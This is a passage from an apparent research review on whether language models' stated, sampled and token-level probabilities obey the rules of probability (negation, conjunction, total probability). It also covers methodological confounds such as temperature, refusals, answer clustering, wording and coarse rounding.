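### Asking linked questions together

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events in one prompt, the profit fell almost to zero, and rounding could account for most of what remained. Asking about an event and its complement together also lowered the profit. Pairing events with a looser logical connection raised it, so answering two questions at once doesn't by itself lower the profit.

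The model evidently can apply the rules of probability to numbers in its prompt. When the prompt lists all the events, it can choose four probabilities that add up to 1 and calculate the other ten from them. These answers are weaker evidence about its credences. If a model gives an event 0.34 in one session and 0.30 when the complement is also in the prompt, the second answer fits better with its other answers, but it isn't necessarily what the model "really" believes. People also usually ask about one event at a time. Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to think through related events before answering a single question.

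Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, found a similar effect with questions about dice, such as the probability of rolling a 5. They asked the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for intuitive judgments of the probabilities of 480 events and their complements, using separate prompts. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.137 on average. When both events were in the same prompt and the model could reason first, this difference was practically zero, and the mean squared distance from the true probabilities fell from 0.093 to 0.07. The separate prompts didn't allow reasoning, so it's unclear from this experiment which of the two changes helped.

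The information available to a model also matters for the most coherent negation result so far. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) repeated an experiment in which Americans judged the likely results of the 2020 presidential election shortly before it took place. For each of the 553 participants, they told GPT-5 to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state. GPT-5 then answered the same 78 questions about Biden's and Trump's chances in single states and in pairs of states.

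| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the sum and 1, two outcomes in one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average gap between the sum and 1, four outcomes in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| Conjunctions rated more probable than a part | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Disjunctions rated less probable than a part | 57.5% | 18.7% |

GPT-5 almost perfectly satisfied the rule for complements but broke the rule for conjunctions in nearly a fifth of cases. This may be because GPT-5's context held only its seven most recent questions and answers, a limit that Imannezhad and colleagues chose to imitate human memory. The six questions about single states came first, so when GPT-5 estimated Biden's chance in Ohio after Trump's, the earlier number was still in the context and GPT-5 could subtract it from 100. The single-state answers soon dropped out of the context during the later questions about pairs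 of states, so GPT-5 could no longer check most conjunctions against their parts.

Li and colleagues cite GPT-5's result as a sign that other models may be more coherent than Qwen, but the comparison isn't fair because Qwen answered each question in a separate request.

The rates of errors with "and" and "or" were also closely related, with a correlation of 0.97 across the 553 simulated participants. In people, the two were almost unrelated. Imannezhad and colleagues infer that a single mechanism produces both errors, and they point to a theory of judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum probability. Ordinary arithmetic could also produce the correlation. Suppose GPT-5 gives $A$ 0.60, $B$ 0.30 and "$A$ and $B$" 0.35, and then works out "$A$ or $B$" with the sum rule as $0.60+0.30-0.35=0.55$. The conjunction is 0.05 above its upper limit, the probability of $B$, and the disjunction is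 0.05 below its lower limit, the probability of $A$. If the model always applied the sum rule, every conjunction error would come with a disjunction error of the same size.

### Inferring a hidden cause

Potash tested a harder rule, the law of total probability, on seven models available in October 2026. He was motivated by Scientist AI, a design for safer AI from the organisation LawZero. The system would predict events without pursuing goals, and it could calculate an answer by averaging over possible hidden explanations. If that average differs from the system's direct answer, the result depends on how the question is broken up.

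One item concerns an invented textile plant that may close by the end of the year. The prompt says that careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and it gives each source's past record and current report. The model has to infer whether one source, the *Vigoum Gazette*, is careful. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The probability of closure is 0.114 if the *Gazette* is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is

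$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307.$$

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation. A model that got all the parts right but gave 0.35 as its direct answer would have a residual of +0.20 log-odds. Other items involve a machine fault that the model must infer from an inspection log, or a claim that combines several smaller claims with invented names. Every model answered the same 1,590 prompts.

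| Model | Mean residual (log-odds) | Mean gap (percentage points) | Wording noise | Persistent part (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 |
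| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent models, within about two percentage points of their own calculations on average. They didn't differ significantly from each other, but both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

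The errors arose mainly when the models had to form their own estimates. On the simpler items that stated every relevant number, no model's mean residual was above 0.055. On the items with several smaller claims and only verbal descriptions, the mean residual was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Haiku.

Turning words into numbers isn't the main difficulty, however. Six of the seven models had mean residuals of 0.11 or less on a version of the machine-fault items that uses words such as "usually". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found similar evidence when 19 models put numbers on such words. Their numbers for opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" came closer to adding up to 100 than people's do.

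Two errors had an identifiable cause. In one item, technicians chose a charging method for each of 300 batteries from two production lines, and the line affected both the choice and how well the batteries lasted. Potash asked how likely a random battery would be to last if it were charged slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the share that lasted among the batteries the technicians charged slowly. That share is too high because most of those batteries came from the better line. The correct answer is 0.605, which follows from the parts of the calculation that DeepSeek gave correctly in other conversations. GLM made the same mistake on the question about fast charging.

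### Wording noise and persistent incoherence

Potash used three wordings to separate noise from persistent incoherence. They began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Averaging a case's three residuals divides the typical noise by $\sqrt3$. If the average is further from zero than the remaining noise can explain, the excess counts as persistent incoherence.

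Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, 0.26, and almost the same noise, but Gemini's residuals have a larger persistent part. Averaging reduces Gemini's noise from 0.50 to 0.29, but its averages were typically about 0.40 from zero, which implies a persistent part of 0.28. GLM's averages were typically about 0.33 from zero, and noise alone would produce 0.31, so its persistent part is only 0.11. Averaging answers over several wordings should therefore remove most of GLM's incoherence but leave much of Gemini's.

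DeepSeek's stated probabilities are almost exactly coherent on most items and far from coherent on a few. The model's persistent part is larger than its mean residual because the calculation squares the residuals, which gives the few large ones more weight.

A fixed correction would not remove the persistent part, because it differs from item to item. The average direction also differs between models. Haiku's direct answers averaged 0.14 log-odds above its calculated ones, while Gemini's averaged 0.11 below.

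The estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 83 cases from 57 items. Only four of the seven models have an interval that excludes zero, and GPT-6.1 Sol's persistent part is significant but small. Potash also asked each wording only once, so the "wording noise" includes sampling randomness. All three wordings told the model to suppose that it had learned the extra information from a completely reliable check. If that phrase skews a model's answers, the resulting error counts as persistent, even though it comes from the readout and not from the model's credences.

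Rewording can serve as a control for negation too. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) describes a test in which simulated agents see a claim, their own earlier probability and their peers' reports. One version negates the claim and converts all the probabilities to match, so the correct answer can be calculated. Another rewords the claim and leaves the numbers unchanged. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of negation from the effect of new wording, which Li and colleagues couldn't do with a single wording.

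### Incoherence as a warning sign

A large residual often means that the model's answer is wrong. In each of Potash's seven models, the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was two to five times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1.

Part of this relationship is arithmetic. If the direct answer and the calculated one differ by 0.6 log-odds, at least one of them must be off by 0.3 or more, so a user can detect a sizeable error without knowing the correct answer. But two answers can also agree and both be wrong. Even when the residual was below 0.1, the direct answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average.

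The residual also doesn't show which answer to trust. Among cases with residuals above 0.5, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku, so replacing direct answers with calculated ones would help some models and harm others. Over all cases, the calculated answer was closer less than half the time for every model.

Longer reasoning wasn't associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least, 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek wrote 16,900 and ranked third in coherence. Because these models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared the three wordings of the same case within each model. The amount of reasoning a wording produced had little correlation with coherence (between −0.08 and +0.13). Every model in the study reasoned before answering, so the study didn't test whether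 reasoning improves coherence compared with answering directly. Its result is therefore compatible with the finding by Matta and colleagues that asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step made its cluster masses more coherent.

### Recovering probabilities from inside a model

If a model's credences were coherent and only its written answers distorted them, researchers might find the coherent numbers inside the model. Zhu and colleagues looked for them in Gemma 2, using the questions about dice. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called *embeddings*. The researchers took the final-layer embedding of each question's last token and trained a small separate network to compress it to ten numbers and then reconstruct it.

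They added one requirement to the training. Reversing the sign of the first of the ten numbers, and leaving the other nine alone, had to produce the embedding of the complementary question. The first number, $z$, then acts as the log-odds of the event:

$$P=\frac{e^{z}}{1+e^{z}}$$

If $z$ is 0.85 for an event, the event's probability is 0.70. Reversing the sign of $z$ gives −0.85 for the complement, which corresponds to a probability of 0.30. The network never received the true probabilities or the ones Gemma had stated. It was trained on 1,728 events and their complements and tested on other combinations of dice.

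| Probabilities for the test events | Average gap between the sum and 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's written answers | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Written answers, each divided by the pair's sum | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.101 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the written ones and correlated at 0.73 with the true probabilities, so Gemma's embeddings contain information about how likely an event is. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some of this information may be lost when the model writes its answer. Their results don't support that suggestion well, because the recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the written ones. The recovery method was also trained to produce coherent probabilities, and dividing each written answer by the sum of the two improved coherence at least as much.

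Results from Gemma's earlier layers show that coherent probabilities can still be wrong. At layer 25, the sum of the recovered probabilities for an event and its complement differed from 1 by only 0.034 on average, but the probabilities' correlation with the true values was −0.76. The network tended to give likely events low probabilities and unlikely events high ones. The training does not prevent this, because swapping the probabilities of every event and its complement leaves each pair's sum unchanged.

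The experiment is therefore compatible with a fault in the readout, but it would have produced coherent numbers even if Gemma had no coherent credences. A better test would use a rule that the training doesn't impose. For example, researchers could check whether the recovered probability of a conjunction is no higher than that of either part. They could also change the first of the ten numbers inside the model and see whether the model's written answers for an event and its complement move in opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues propose a similar intervention.

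## What can distort a comparison of the three kinds of probability

Matta and colleagues found that one Qwen model violated the product rule by 0.257 on average when they used cluster mass, and by 0.060 when they used verbalized confidence. Saturation explains much of the difference, but the procedures also differed. To measure cluster mass, the researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5, discarded refusals and had a judge sort the rest. They got the verbalized confidence from a follow-up request at temperature 0. Such choices can hide a real violation, or create an apparent one even when the model's credences are perfectly coherent.

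### Temperature

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in each of two independent claims, and therefore 0.64 in their conjunction. It gets three separate yes/no questions and answers each in one word without reasoning. At temperature 1 it says "yes" with exactly those probabilities. At temperature $T$, a probability $p$ becomes

$$p_T=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

| Temperature | "Yes" to each claim | "Yes" to the conjunction | Product of the two claims | Conjunction minus product |
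|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.571 | 0.444 | +0.127 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.941 | 0.760 | 0.886 | −0.126 |
| 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.909 | 0.992 | −0.083 |
| Near 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

At temperature 0.5 the product rule fails by 0.126, even though the model's credences have not changed. The answers would be incoherent even if the claims weren't independent, because two claims at 0.941 require a conjunction of at least 0.882, and the conjunction here is at 0.760. A negation test would not detect the problem. If the model gives the negation of a claim 0.2 at temperature 1, it gives it 0.059 at temperature 0.5, and 0.941 and 0.059 still add up to 1. The same sampled answers can therefore pass one coherence test and fail another purely because of the temperature.

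Sampling temperature distorts probabilities estimated from sampled answers much more than the other two kinds. Researchers can read token probabilities before any sampling, and temperature affects a stated probability only by changing which number the model writes.

The formula works only for one-step answers, so running it backwards can't correct a reasoning model's cluster masses. When a model reasons first, temperature changes the probability of every token in the reasoning as well as the answer. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) notes that lower temperatures make answers agree more often, but that adding up all the paths to an answer is intractable. Lowering the temperature can even make an answer less likely when the formula predicts the opposite. Suppose a model starts its reasoning in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and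 0.3. The most likely start always leads to "yes" and the other two always lead to "no". At temperature 1, "no" has a mass of 0.6. At temperature 0.5, its mass falls to 0.53, although the formula predicts a rise to 0.69. Near temperature 0, the model almost always answers "yes".

Choosing the temperature that gives the best calibration doesn't solve the problem either. Lamb and colleagues fitted temperatures for three models on three sets of questions. For plain sample shares, the best values ranged from 1.09 to 2.41, all above the usual settings of 0.5 and 1. But if a model's credences match its answer frequencies at temperature 1, a higher temperature breaks the product rule, as the first row of the table shows. For a Mistral model on trivia questions, the calibration error also rose from 0.062 at temperature 0.5 to 0.175 at 1, then fell to 0.064 at 1.18, which suggests that something besides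 temperature differed between the runs.

### Refusals

A model may decline to answer, or reason for so long that it hits the token limit. Matta and colleagues drop such replies and divide by the number that remain. They do this for each question separately, so two linked questions can end up with very different denominators. Here is an invented case with 16 replies to each question:

| | Most common answer | Other answers | Refusals | Mass without refusals | Share of all 16 replies |
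|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full question | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Second subquestion | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Without the refusals, the model seems more confident in the full question than in the easier subquestion, so the entailment test counts a violation. Including the refusals in the denominator removes it. Leaving out refusals can also hide a violation. If the model gives one answer in 12 of 16 replies to the full question, and in six of only eight usable replies to the subquestion, both masses are 0.75 and the test counts no violation.

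Neither denominator is right, because a refusal doesn't show which answer the model would have given. Researchers can instead calculate the lowest and highest possible values. If the model had answered every time, it might have given the most common answer in all eight refused cases or in none of them, so that answer's probability mass is between 0.50 and 1.00. That range includes values below 0.75, so the counts don't establish a violation. With one refusal and 15 identical answers, the range would be 0.94 to 1.00, and the counts would still establish a violation.

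The other two readouts are also missing some cases, for different reasons. Matta and colleagues discard a stated probability if their software can't find a number in the reply, and a token probability if neither "True" nor "False" is among the model's top predictions. Averages for the three readouts may therefore cover somewhat different sets of questions.

### Sorting the answers

Suppose a full question and its subquestion each get ten replies of "London" and six of "Camden", a district of London. If the judge groups all 16 replies as having the same meaning for the full question but separates "London" from "Camden" for the subquestion, the largest masses are 1.00 and 0.625. Entailment then seems to fail, even though the two sets of replies are identical. Either grouping is defensible, but the same one should be used for both questions.

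The judge that Matta and colleagues used can't ensure this, because it starts a new list of labels for every question. It also sorts the replies one by one, so their order could matter. If "London" comes first, the judge may put "Camden" under that label, but if "Camden" comes first, "London" doesn't fit and gets a new label.

They defend their judge by citing an audit by Lamb and colleagues that found 94% of clustering to be accurate. But that audit tested a different method, the small implication model that Kuhn and colleagues introduced, on ten replies to each of 100 questions. Claude 4.5 checked the clusters, and the researchers then reviewed its verdicts by hand. The 94% figure therefore doesn't measure how well a Qwen judge sorts answers.

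Even an accuracy of 94% would leave many errors in a test that combines several questions. If 94% is the share of questions sorted correctly, and errors are independent, all three questions in a conjunction test are sorted correctly only about 83% of the time. The figure may be higher for studies that drop refusals, because most errors in the audit were refusals that the implication model had split into separate clusters.

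Hoche and colleagues report much worse results for implication models. The average similarity score was only 0.29 across 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." It was 0.27 when one answer was a sentence and the other just the name. By contrast, a general-purpose sentence encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, scored contradictory answers too high, with an average of 0.91 for pairs in which only the key fact had changed.

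These results are compatible with the 94%. Lamb and colleagues put ten worked examples in each prompt, which probably kept the answers short and similar in form. Answers to linked questions are often less uniform. A model may answer a two-step question with an explanation and its subquestion with a single name, and an implication model would then split the longer answers into separate groups more often. This lowers the probability mass of the answer to the full question and can hide an entailment violation.

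Answers that contain numbers or dates can also be sorted into the wrong clusters. Lamb and colleagues found that implication models often separate "20" from "twenty" but can merge nearby dates, such as 20 December 1988 and 19 December 1988. They convert numbers to digits and dates to a standard format before sorting. This step is especially important for a converse pair, because the answer to one question may be a name and the answer to the other a number. If "14" and "fourteenth" are put in different clusters, the number loses probability mass for a reason that can't affect the name.

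### Wording

Linked questions always differ in wording, so a gap between their probabilities should be compared with how far a probability moves when only the wording changes. Matta and colleagues measured this on 1,500 facts with two phrasings each. In their main model, the largest cluster mass moved by 0.163 on average. That is nearly two thirds of the 0.257 by which the same readout departed from the product rule, and the conjunction test compares three differently worded prompts rather than two.

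Simply subtracting 0.163 from 0.257 would be misleading because the facts came from a different collection than the two-step questions, and both figures include error from sampling only 16 replies. The measure can also miss changes because it compares the probability of the most likely answer under each phrasing, even if those answers differ. If a model answers "Vienna" in 80% of its replies to one phrasing and "Graz" in 80% of its replies to the other, the recorded shift is zero.

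The figures for nine other models range from 0.252 to 0.677, but they give the spread between the highest and lowest cluster mass over about six phrasings of each of 35 facts. The main model's 0.163 is the average gap between two values, and six values naturally spread out further than two. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, the spread over six is about 2.2 times the average gap between two, so 0.163 corresponds to a spread of about 0.37. Six of the nine models exceed that. Verbalized confidence was steadier than cluster mass in all but two of the nine, the Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the spread was 0.545 for verbalized confidence and 0.280 for cluster mass.

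A well-calibrated readout can still shift in these ways. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of estimating confidence on nine models, including stated probabilities and the probability of "True". It checked whether the estimates stayed the same when the prompt or answer was paraphrased, and whether they changed when the answer's meaning changed. Well-calibrated methods often failed one of these checks. The study left out methods based on repeated sampling, so it doesn't show how cluster mass compares.

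A simulation in the same paper shows that stability alone can be misleading. One artificial estimator bases its probabilities on how hard each question is and ignores the answer it is supposed to rate. It is almost perfectly calibrated and ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one 83% of the time. Its probability stays the same when the answer is reworded, but also when the answer's meaning changes. Applied to linked statements, such an estimator would pass every paraphrase test but fail badly on negation. For example, it might give 0.8 to both a claim and its negation, since both are equally hard.

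### What comes before the answer

Token probabilities depend on the preceding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* isolates this effect in five open models on four sets of questions. It keeps each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and measures the token probabilities of that answer in different contexts. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, not the probability of a word such as "True".

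The average token score for an answer was 0.149 when only the question came before it and 0.732 when it followed its original prompt, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The prompt also affected whether token scores or stated confidence better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. With only the question, a correct answer had a higher token score than an incorrect one 56.8% of the time, compared with 70.2% for stated confidence. With the original prompt, the figure for token scores rose to 75.7%. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the better measure changed by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain.

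Most of the shift came from the instruction. Moving the label "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the reply made little difference, but asking for a short guess removed the advantage of stated confidence, even when the prompt never mentioned probability. In a test of linked questions, an instruction that appears in only one of the prompts could therefore produce a gap by itself. Matta and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the same true-or-false question after every proposed answer, though another fixed prompt might have given different results.

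Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is written. On trivia questions, models gave 0.114 more confidence to the standard form of a correct answer than to another accepted form. Across all the question sets, they gave only 0.056 more to a correct answer than to a plausible wrong one, so an answer's form can affect stated confidence more than its correctness does. Researchers who ask a model to rate the same answer in two linked questions should write it identically in each.

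### Coarse numbers

Models use very few of the available numbers when they state their confidence. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. It gave only eight different values over the whole set: 0.98 and every multiple of 0.05 from 0.6 to 0.95 except 0.8. More than half of its answers were exactly 0.95. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found the same pattern in six models. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its answers. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20.

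Rounding of this kind can cause a violation. The eight values don't include 0.80, so a model with credences of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64 might write 0.85, 0.85 and 0.65. The product of the first two is 0.72, which is 0.07 more than the third. Rounding can also conceal a violation. If a model's credences in a claim and its negation are 0.93 and 0.03, it may well write 0.95 and 0.05, which add up to 1.

Coarse probabilities often tie, and studies treat ties differently. A tie passes Matta and colleagues' entailment test but fails Freedman and Toni's. A model that writes 0.95 for every claim would have a violation rate of 0% under the first test and 100% under the second. Cluster masses from 16 replies are also coarse, with at most 17 possible values, but they usually tie less often because they don't depend on the few numbers a model tends to write.

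One remedy is to average the possible numbers, weighted by the probabilities the model gave their digits. For example, if a model writes "95" but gave the first digit a probability of 0.7 of being 9 and 0.3 of being 8, and the second digit a probability of 1 of being 5, the weighted average is 92. On the film reviews, this method raised the number of distinct values from eight to 630, and on three other datasets from 11 or 12 to between 1,466 and 2,227. Merdjanovska and colleagues treat the two digits as independent, which is an approximation. The result mixes verbalized confidence with token probabilities, so a comparison should list it separately.

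### Controls for a fair comparison

Researchers should measure all three kinds of probability on the same propositions, in new conversations, and let the model reason before answering either for all three or for none. If the model reasons first, they should average its token probabilities over the same replies they group into clusters, sampled at temperature 1. They should score only the questions for which all three measurements give a value, report how many questions this excludes, and state the range of scores that would have been possible if the model had answered the questions it refused.

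For open answers, the judge should group the replies to linked questions together, using one list of labels and a random order. Regrouping a sample in a different order would show how often the groups change. Yes/no questions make most of this work unnecessary and suit all three kinds of probability.

Each linked pair also needs a paraphrase of one of its questions, with the same number of replies. If the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to a total that is off from 1 by 0.18, and two wordings of the statement differ by 0.16, negation has added little. If the wordings differ by only 0.03, wording is an unlikely cause. Repeating the test in several wordings, as Potash did, would then separate noise from persistent incoherence. Ties should have a separate column in the results. The readouts should be compared on questions where their confidence is similar, as Li and colleagues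 did, so that saturation doesn't determine the outcome.

A simulated model with known, coherent credences can test the comparison procedure. Suppose its credences are 0.8, 0.8 and their product, 0.64. When each readout is applied to them, token probabilities at temperature 1 satisfy the product rule exactly. Cluster masses at temperature 0.5 miss it by 0.126 even with unlimited samples, and stated probabilities rounded up to the nearest of Qwen's eight values miss it by 0.07. The same three results from a real model would therefore not be evidence that its credences conflict.
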